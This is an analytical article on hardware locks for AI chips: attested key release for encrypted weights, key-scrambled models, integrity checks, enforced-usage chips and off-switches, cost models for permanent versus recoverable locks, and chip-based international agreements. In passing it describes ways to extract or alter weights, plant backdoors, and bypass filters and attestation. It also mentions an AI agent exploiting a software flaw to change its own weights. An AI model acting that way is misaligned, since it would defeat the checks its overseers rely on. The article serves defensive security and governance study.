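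The energy figure overstates the design's advantage over a GPU in a server. Li estimates that a GPU uses 201 picojoules per operation, 160 of them to fetch the weight from memory. That's reasonable for one person using a laptop, but a server that answers 32 people at once can fetch each weight once and use it 32 times. This cuts the fetching energy to 5 picojoules per operation and the total to 46, so the advantage falls from about 50 times to about 11.

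In this design the host keeps even more control than with the HC1. The chip only multiplies by its fixed weights, while the host breaks text into tokens, stores the conversation, computes which earlier words matter to the current one, and picks the next word. This also limits the speed, which Li estimates at 10 to 20 tokens a second on an ordinary laptop processor.

Li also argues that hardwiring helps keep a private model secret. Copying weights from a GPU's software takes less than an hour, whereas reading them out of the circuitry means stripping the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope. Li estimates that this would cost more than $50,000, but the cost may be several times higher. The paper also says the work takes three to six months and renting the laboratory costs at least $5,000 a day, so $50,000 would cover at most ten days.

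But there may be cheaper ways to extract the weights. Li acknowledges that fixed weights draw power in a repeatable pattern, and that an attacker could infer the weights by measuring this pattern over millions of cycles. The chip's owner also controls the host, which supplies inputs to the chip and receives some of the results. Since those results come from simple multiplication, the owner might be able to calculate part of the weights without opening the chip. An attacker needs to succeed only once, because every chip of that model holds the same weights.

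A compromise is to hardwire most of a model and leave one part programmable. *HaShiFlex* (Herbst, Pellauer and Reda, 2025) does this for MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition model, and evaluates the design with chip-design software. The design processes 1.21 million images a second with the last layer programmable and 4 million with every layer fixed, so the programmable layer reduces speed by about 70%. That layer also chooses the label for each image, so an intruder who could rewrite it could make a camera report a stop sign as a speed limit, even if the other layers were permanent.

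### Accelerators that need a secret key

A developer can also publish a scrambled model that works properly only on chips holding the right key. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a scheme for large language models.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose part of a model takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and computes a + 2b + 3c, so its weights are 1, 2 and 3. The developer publishes the weights in the order 3, 1, 2. A chip with the key rearranges the inputs to *c*, *a*, *b* and gets

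3c + a + 2b,

which is the right answer. A chip without the key computes 3a + b + 2c.

LLA does this in one layer of the model, with between 256 and 8,192 values in groups of 16. Scrambling random values has little effect on a large model, so LLA uses values that feed a few unusually large numbers on which the model depends heavily.

A key for a model has a weakness that an ordinary passcode doesn't. A flash chip rejects a passcode with one wrong bit, but a model with a nearly right key may give nearly right answers, and an attacker can use the improvement as a guide. Li and colleagues therefore blend the chosen values together before scrambling them, so that each one carries a similar share of the important information. In matrix form, if *h* is the list of values and *W* the weights that follow, the model computes

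hW = (hRK)(KᵀRᵀW),

where *R* does the blending, *K* is the secret rearrangement, and Kᵀ and Rᵀ undo them. The published file contains only the finished product KᵀRᵀW, and the chip supplies *K*. When the team left out the blending, some wrong keys still gave a fairly good model.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four models of 4 to 8 billion weights, using an ordinary NVIDIA workstation GPU. Wrong keys made all four unusable. A 7,168-bit key, enough for 2,048 values, added less than 0.1% to the computation. The researchers describe the circuit that would hold the key but report no finished chip.

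They also attacked their own scheme, assuming that a thief has the scrambled file and can query a working chip. In two hours, the best attack returned at most 86% of the values to their correct places when LLA had scrambled 256 of them, and at most 38% when it had scrambled 8,192. Shuffling resisted the attack better than an earlier method that flips the signs of values, for which the attack recovered one model's entire key. Even so, two hours on one workstation is a weak test, because a thief with a thousand GPUs and a month would have 360,000 times as much computing power.

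The paper concedes that such a thief could skip the key and train a replacement for the scrambled layer by imitating a working chip. In the larger of the two models with the simplest layer design, that layer has

2 × 4,096 × 16,384 ≈ 134 million weights,

under 2% of the model. Relearning it should be far cheaper than training the whole model, so LLA looks more like a licence check than a vault.

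It also doesn't protect integrity by itself, because the chip unscrambles whatever file it receives and can't detect whether someone has altered it. If a developer publishes one file for all customers, all their chips need the same key, so a thief who extracts the key from one chip can run the model anywhere.

### Encrypted weights for attested chips

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the nearest thing to a weight lock on widely used AI chips. It's a product, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on three generations of GPU: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps for getting a model's decryption key to an approved machine, which come down to these:

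1. The developer encrypts the model, signs the software that will run it, and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The operator starts that software in a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor isolates from everything else on the server.
3. The virtual machine asks a key service for the key and returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software, tied to a fresh random number.
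4. The key service compares the evidence with approved values. It refuses if the evidence is old, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The design combines a permanent part, the GPU's fused identity key, with parts that can change. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. In confidential mode, the GPU also turns off its main debug connection and gives the server's management controller only basic health readings.

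Confidential mode is an ordinary setting that the operator can turn off, but the GPU can then no longer produce the evidence that the key service requires, so it never receives the weights. OpenTitan protects a customer's data in much the same way when it reopens a chip for repair, because the reopened chip can no longer compute the old keys.

The approach can also lock safety configuration. If the developer puts the filters and thresholds into the signed software, an operator who edits them changes the software's digest, and the key service rejects the altered version. To loosen or tighten a filter, the developer signs new software and updates the list of approved values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the old values too, in case the new version has to be withdrawn. This works only for private weights, because an operator running a published model already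 has the weights and can run them without the filters.

The slowdown is small. NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of between 1% and 7.5% on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs running a model of 397 billion weights, depending on how many requests the server handled at once.

### What attestation leaves open

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design should stop an administrator from reading weights in memory or copying them from a disk. It doesn't protect against physical attacks, information that leaks through side channels such as timing, or flaws in the software that runs the model. Nertney and Mandakolathur instead say it covers basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens on the connections between chips, but not sophisticated ones. This basic protection varies, because Hopper servers that combine eight GPUs leave the links between the GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts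 them.

The threat model also excludes a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key service. That administrator can recover every customer's copy, so the service is a natural place to require approval from several key holders.

Buyers have to take much of the rest on trust. Census Labs' *Challenging the boundaries of CC* found that attestation worked as expected, but that outsiders can't check the firmware it depends on. NVIDIA's white paper mentions the fused identity key but gives no map of the other fuses. It lists attacks that reinstall old software among those it covers, but doesn't say whether a fused counter stops them or how often such a counter could rise. It also doesn't explain how NVIDIA reopens a faulty GPU that a customer returns, or whether the reopened GPU keeps its identity.

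Caliptra's public fuse map gives some idea of which fuses future accelerators may contain, since AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. The map doesn't show what a particular product contains, because each maker decides which fuses to include and which to burn. A developer sending private weights to a customer's machines would have to ask the chip's maker which fuses the chip has and which are burned.

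OPAQUE's open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, applies the same method to chips from several makers and is still a developer preview. Outsiders can't repeat the company's hardware tests using only the public materials. According to Help Net Security, the downloadable demonstration runs the key service and the model's machine as one ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a real key. The public checks also skip the GPU's cryptographic evidence. Passing them shows that software follows the standard's rules, but developers still have to test the machines they plan to use.

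### Withdrawing access

OPAQUE says that a developer can withdraw access later if conditions change, but this may not affect machines that already have the key. The emergency procedure in NVIDIA's lifecycle appendix stops the key service from releasing keys to machines that request them afterwards. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up, so a machine that has already passed it can keep using the weights in its memory.

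The weights should become unreadable at the next restart, because the GPU destroys its temporary keys whenever it resets. If an operator's machines each restart once every 30 days, at evenly spread times, the weights stay readable for an average of 15 days after access is withdrawn. An operator who wants to keep the model can leave the machines on.

A developer could shorten this by having the signed software request permission again every day and erase the weights if it gets no reply. The operator can't remove that step without changing the software's digest and losing the key at the next start. Daily requests require a clock that the operator can't slow down, but the software could instead count the model's answers and request permission after every 100,000. Either way, the hospital's model would stop working if the developer's service was down for long enough or the developer went out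 of business.

An operator can stop a machine more directly by clearing the "ready" setting, which records whether a GPU has passed attestation. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, clearing it after the GPU has passed prevents the driver from loading until the whole virtual machine restarts. This is useful to an operator who suspects a break-in, but it gives an off-site developer no control.

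### Between loading and use

Most of these checks end once the weights have loaded, which leaves the GPU's working copy unchecked.

Tinfoil (2026) narrows the gap for stored weights. Its Modelwrap system borrows a method that Android phones have used since 2013 to check their system software. It divides the weights file into small blocks and arranges their digests in a tree with a single digest at the top, which the machine includes in its attestation. Whenever the machine reads a block from disk, it checks the block against the tree and rejects it if it doesn't match.

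A 70 GB model split into 4,096-byte blocks has about 17 million of them, and their 32-byte digests take up roughly 550 MB. The machine can start reading without hashing the whole file first, and it catches any later change to the disk. But once a block is in the GPU's memory, the machine has no reason to read it from disk again, so Modelwrap's check no longer applies to it.

Confidential computing protects the working copy by controlling access to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that other devices can't reach the confidential virtual machine's memory by default, and that everything passing between the processor and the GPU carries a code that reveals tampering. This should block the route that Eclypsium used. Each GPU also belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so another customer can't run a Rowhammer attack from the same chip. But software inside the virtual machine, including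 an AI agent that finds a flaw in the program running it, can still change the weights.

Could the chip recheck its weights during use? Checking everything before each answer would take far too long, but checking a random sample is quick. How well it works depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by changing 0.02% of the weights, scattered evenly through a model stored at 8 bits per weight. A block of 4,096 weights escapes untouched with probability

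(1 − 0.0002)^4,096 ≈ 44%,

so a check of ten random blocks would miss the backdoor only about once in 3,600 tries. If the attacker changes a single weight, though, even a check of 1,000 blocks has only a 0.006% chance of finding it.

A continuous check in the background would do better. At 5 GB a second, it would read 70 GB of weights every 14 seconds, using less than 0.2% of a modern data-centre GPU's memory bandwidth. It would find any lasting change within one pass, even a single flipped bit. But if the checker runs as ordinary software beside the model, an intruder who can alter the weights can probably alter the checker too. It would need its own protected circuit, with the correct digests stored where the model's software can't write.

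### Chips that enforce usage rules

The most changeable designs would control how people use a chip but not which model they run on it. They are proposals, and no maker sells an AI accelerator built around them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would place a second processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor what goes into and out of the accelerator and block anything that breaks its current rules. The rules might, for example, allow only weights signed by certain developers or cap the amount of computing used to train a single model.

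An owner could update the rules alone, or the chip could require signatures from a group of states. In the second case, the permanent part is the list of who may sign, as it is when a maker fuses a digest of several public keys. Being able to update the rules makes flexHEGs adaptable, which matters because nobody knows which rules will seem sensible in ten years. But a chip bought under one set of rules may later have to obey another. If the states can't agree on a change, the old rules stay in force even after everyone has recognised a mistake in them.

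*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a narrower mechanism, in which each chip would work only while it holds a current authorisation whose signature covers a fresh random number from the chip. Each of the chip's many security blocks would check the authorisation separately, so an attacker with a laser or a probe would have to defeat many of them.

Renewed authorisation is better than attested key release for withdrawing access, because the chip stops when its authorisation runs out, even if it decrypted the weights weeks ago and the operator never restarts it. But the chip doesn't check the weights, so an authorised chip will also run an altered model. A thief can also avoid the off-switch by moving the weights to a chip without one.

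If chips turn off unless their authorisation is renewed, ordinary failures become dangerous. Suppose authorisations last 30 days, each chip renews on the last day, and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the signing service goes down for three days, a tenth of the chips stop working. Renewing ten days early would prevent that, and the only drawback is that a deliberate shutdown would take longer. Early renewal wouldn't help if the signing key were permanently lost, because every chip would then stop within a month.

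## How should irreversibility be weighed against recovery?

A designer choosing between a permanent lock and a recovery path can compare the money lost if the locked item has to change with the money lost if the wrong person uses the recovery path. The designer can make this comparison separately for each item that a chip protects, and the answer may differ between two items on the same chip.

### Comparing the two costs

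Take one protected item and consider the whole working life of the devices that hold it. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the owner will need to make an authorised change.
- *C* is the cost if that change is impossible.
- *r* is the chance that someone abuses the recovery path.
- *D* is the damage from that abuse.
- *K* is the cost of running the recovery path, including guarding keys and paying staff.

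Averaged over many similar fleets, a permanent lock costs *qC* and a recoverable one costs *rD* + *K*. Permanence is therefore cheaper when

qC < rD + K.

Attacks that work equally well against both designs don't affect the choice between them. If laser attacks would cause an average loss of *A* with either lock, *A* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. So *r* should count only the abuse that a permanent lock would have prevented. That includes abuse of a stolen passcode, but not a voltage fault that skips the signature check on either kind of chip. Including such faults makes recovery look more dangerous than it is.

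*C* is the cost of the cheapest way to deal with the problem, which may not be new hardware. If a $20 million filter would contain a faulty model well enough, *C* is $20 million plus the cost of any harm the filter doesn't prevent.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 10,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each. The price is realistic, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same figure for NVIDIA's H100, but the other numbers here are invented. If the company can't make a necessary change, it has to replace every chip, so

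C = 10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million.

With a 5% chance of needing the change, permanence costs an average of $15 million. Suppose that abuse of the recovery path would do $1 billion of damage and that running the path costs $2 million. Permanence is then cheaper when

$15 million < r × $1 billion + $2 million,

which means when *r* is above 1.3%. If the chips last five years, that is about 0.26% a year, or one abuse every 380 years or so.

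If the recovery path erases the weights before the chip reopens, an intruder gets working hardware but no model. If this cuts the damage to $100 million, the break-even value of *r* rises to 13%. The company can then accept ten times the risk of a break-in, although erasing the weights doesn't make one less likely.

The result also depends heavily on how likely the company is to need a change:

| Chance of needing a change | Break-even *r* if abuse costs $1 billion | Break-even *r* if abuse costs $100 million |
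|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 58% |
| 50% | 14.8% | None |

In the last case, allowing recovery is cheaper even if abuse is certain. But if the chance of needing a change is below about 0.7%, a permanent lock is cheaper even if nobody abuses the recovery path, because the path costs more to run than it saves.

### Why nobody knows r

The company can estimate *q* from how often it has had to withdraw a model, and it can get *C* and *K* from its suppliers and its payroll. It has much less to go on for *r*. Abuse of a recovery path is rare, and ten thousand chips that share a key count as only one observation, because a single theft exposes them all. To be 95% confident that *r* is below 1.3%, the company would need records of about 229 comparable fleets that had all reached the end of their lives without an abuse, because

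(1 − 0.013)^229 ≈ 5%.

Nobody has records like that for AI accelerators, and the designs change with every generation. A company can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own experience. If *r* is really 5%, nineteen companies out of twenty will never suffer an abuse, and all nineteen may conclude that their precautions work.

Counts of known flaws are of limited help in choosing between permanent and passcode-unlocked locks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel tally of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Many of these would presumably weaken a permanent lock too, so they don't favor either design. The tally also doesn't show how often attackers exploited the vulnerabilities.

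Past attack rates may also fail to predict future ones. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how its EPYC Milan server processors decrypt firmware, but gave no technical details. Nobody publicly showed that the flaw was exploitable until 2026, when Shen and Qin used it to run their own code on the chip's security processor (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Someone estimating the risk in 2025 could easily have treated the flaw as harmless. AI may speed up such discoveries. *Mjolnir* (2026), for example, uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and circuit designs.

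A designer can sometimes decide without a good estimate of *r*. If experts' guesses range from 0.1% to 5%, the designer can't decide the billion-dollar case, where the break-even is 1.3%, but can decide the $100 million case, where every guess is well below the break-even of 13%. Spending money to limit the damage may therefore be more useful than spending it on a better estimate of *r*.

### Item by item

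Applied to the items that an AI chip might protect, the comparison gives quite different answers:

| Item | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Device secrets | Permanent, with room for new random data | Owners seldom need to change them, and a thief who can rewrite them can impersonate the device |
| Verification keys | Permanent, with spares and revocation | Anyone who can install a new key can approve anything |
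| Version counters | Permanent | The developer can re-sign an old release under a higher number |
| Debug access | Permanently closed on most chips | Replacing one faulty chip costs far less than exposing the weights |
| Approved model's digest | Recoverable by signed update | The owner will almost certainly want another model |
| Safety thresholds | Recoverable, with stricter checks for loosening | A wrong threshold does harm until someone corrects it |
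| Weights | Replaceable, with erasure before the chip reopens | Models change often, and the developer usually has another copy |

Permanence is easiest to justify for the version counter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company will need an older release, and that re-signing and testing it would cost $50,000. Permanence then costs $2,500 on average, which is too little to run a recovery path for 10,000 chips. Permanence is hardest to justify for the approved model's digest. If there is a 95% chance that the company will want a new model, and it would then have to replace all its chips, permanence costs $285 million on average. Even with $1 billion at stake, *r* would have to be above 28% to justify that cost.

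**Device secrets** cause problems if they leak. Older AMD server processors signed attestations with a fixed key that AMD couldn't replace, so firmware updates couldn't help after a theft. Using only software, Shen and Qin extracted even the root secret behind Milan's newer, replaceable keys. Caliptra reduces this problem by letting owners add random data to renew a device's identity. CHIPS Alliance (2025) also presents this as a benefit for second-hand buyers, who don't have to inherit the previous owner's identity or trust a certificate that nobody can revoke.

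**Verification keys** are the hardest case, because both kinds of mistake do serious damage. Spare keys and a second signature scheme reduce the owner's need for changes without letting anyone add a key later. If they solved four out of five problems, *q* would fall from 5% to 1%, and the break-even *r* in the invented example would fall from 1.3% to 0.1%, making permanence much easier to defend.

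The maker can permanently close debug access on most of the fleet if it leaves a few chips open to repair, so that it can still investigate common faults. CHIPS Alliance also wants chips to measure and attest their debug settings, because some of these settings let an operator read customers' unencrypted data.

**Safety thresholds** are easier to protect if the chip treats tightening a filter differently from loosening it. A thief whose key can only tighten the filter could make a hospital's model refuse ordinary questions, which is a nuisance and occasionally dangerous, but couldn't switch the filter off. Loosening should need more approvals, but it must remain possible because a filter can be too strict.

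The conclusion about the weights assumes that a second copy exists. If the owner has to keep a secure backup of fine-tuned weights, *K* should include the cost of that backup.

### A promise that binds the owner

An owner can gain by giving up the freedom to make changes, which the formula treats as a pure benefit. Suppose a cloud company promises never to read the private models that customers run on its machines. If it keeps a recovery key, customers have to trust its present and future managers, and any court or buyer that might take control of it, to keep that promise. Some customers will pay more for a service with no recovery key because it removes the need for that trust.

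Let *B* be the value of being believed. Permanence is then the better choice when

qC < rD + K + B.

In the invented example with $1 billion at stake, if *r* is 0.5%, permanence costs $15 million and recovery costs $7 million. The company should still choose permanence if customers' trust is worth more than $8 million to it.

Apple made this kind of promise with Cloud Key Vault, its system for password backups. The firmware of Apple's hardware security modules sets the rules for opening a backup, including the limit on wrong guesses. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the administrative access cards that allowed changes to this firmware "have been destroyed". If anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the private key, the modules delete the key. Each affected user then gets a message that their backup is gone, and can enrol again.

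Apple could reasonably do this because most users would lose very little. Someone who still has a working iPhone presumably still has their passwords and can make a new backup, so only people who had lost all their devices would be in serious trouble. An AI developer that destroyed the only means of correcting a hospital's model would do much more harm, and would do it to patients who had no part in the decision.

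Apple's promise covers only the existing modules, and Apple could presumably build new ones with different rules and ask users to move to them. Users also have to take Apple's word that it destroyed the cards, since they can't tell a destroyed card from a hidden one. A burnt fuse is somewhat easier to verify, because a chip can include the fuse's state in a signed attestation. Outsiders then have to trust the chip and its maker, but not the owner who made the promise.

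### Promises between rival states

Binding promises matter most between parties that don't trust each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a state may see an advantage in breaking an agreement on AI, so the others will want to check its compliance. If the state can reconfigure its chips whenever it likes, inspectors can learn little from examining them about what they will do later.

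Checks built into AI chips work only if certain firmware is always running, but hardware often lets its owner turn off the signature check at start-up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers an update that would permanently remove that option. Some vendors have already tried this on other products and left flaws that attackers could exploit, so a state would be unwise to rely on such an update alone.

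Another weak point is the private key that a chip uses to sign reports of its location. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that extracts this key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They mention enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering. Destroying the chip would protect the key, but it would also be permanent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious agreement, in which AI chips enforce shared rules and accept new ones only when all or most member states have signed them. No state could abandon such an agreement suddenly, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips that don't enforce the rules, but the others would have time to react.

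Surprisingly, the lock may make the agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth *U*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *w*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

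U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the agreement holds while *w*, the cheat's chance of winning, is below about 74%. Suppose the agreement relies on inspections, and *w* is 60% because the other side can respond at once. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, while keeping the agreement is worth 1. Now suppose the chips enforce the rules, and one state secretly finds a way around the lock. Its rival's chips stay locked even after the rival finds out, so *w* might be 80%. Cheating is then worth 1.08, and the agreement fails.

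The 60% and 80% figures are invented, but Aarne and Petrie also think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, for the same reason. They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look less tempting than it would be. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for *w* would fall from 74% to about 68%.

### The cost of a mistaken rule

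People who write permanent rules also have to get them right the first time, which is hard in a field that changes as quickly as AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that researchers can't foresee all the uses governments might find for hardware controls, or know whether those uses will be desirable. Because new hardware takes years to reach the market, they recommend starting research early and favouring mechanisms that people can adapt later.

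An international standard would also make mistakes far more expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. That is 400 times the replacement cost in the invented example. With the same 5% chance of needing a change, the expected cost of permanence would be $6 billion, and a rule about AI is probably more likely to need changing than a signing key.

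Aarne and Petrie suggest making each version of the rules expire. The first versions might last a month so that the states could fix bugs quickly, and later versions could last longer as confidence in the firmware grew. They also consider a ratchet that lets the rules become looser but never stricter. This would protect chip owners from abusive new demands, but the states couldn't tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger, and nobody could force an owner to install a security fix. If a filter threshold could only become stricter, doctors would be stuck with any setting that was too strict.

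### Who counts as authorised?

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on which changes are authorised and which are abuse. Suppose a government orders a hospital's supplier to loosen a filter. The government would include this in *q* as a necessary change, while the hospital might include it in *r* as abuse. They could then disagree about whether the lock should be permanent, even if they agreed on all the facts.

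*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who should set a chip's rules. If a hospital runs a published model on a chip it owns, the hospital seems the right choice, because it will bear the consequences of a bad setting. If it runs a developer's private model, the developer needs a veto over any recovery that would expose the weights. The developer has a weaker claim to a veto over a stricter filter, because that change can't expose anything.

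Governments are also starting to claim a role. By early December 2026, leaders in the US Congress had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. The Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This would show where the chips are but wouldn't let anyone disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, so whoever issued the licences could stop a foreign owner's machines.

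NVIDIA has also moved away from its insistence on optional software. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate their chips for US government audits. Those customers know about the software but can no longer decline it.

If several states share the authority, they have to choose between unanimity and voting. Unanimity makes abusive rules unlikely, but it is slow, and the state most willing to take risks can block every restriction. With voting, the other states can overrule one that objects. For example, if new rules need seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes cannot stop the others from slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

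A veto is particularly dangerous if one state has secretly defeated the lock, because that state could refuse to sign the repair and keep its rivals bound by rules it no longer has to follow. Expiry dates make this worse, because the same state could also refuse to sign any new version and let its rivals' chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules, but in a group of three, any two could then threaten the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the chips attest which version they run, and keeping each state's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions.

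*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or worked out who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one doesn't respond.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more modest option, in which a state licenses its own chips while its rival watches. Only a small, known set of the state's chips could approve licences, and the rival would monitor all communication with them. The rival could see every approval but couldn't block any, so it couldn't use the system to shut down the state's chips. It could still try to sabotage the approving chips, so the state would want to keep well-guarded spares.
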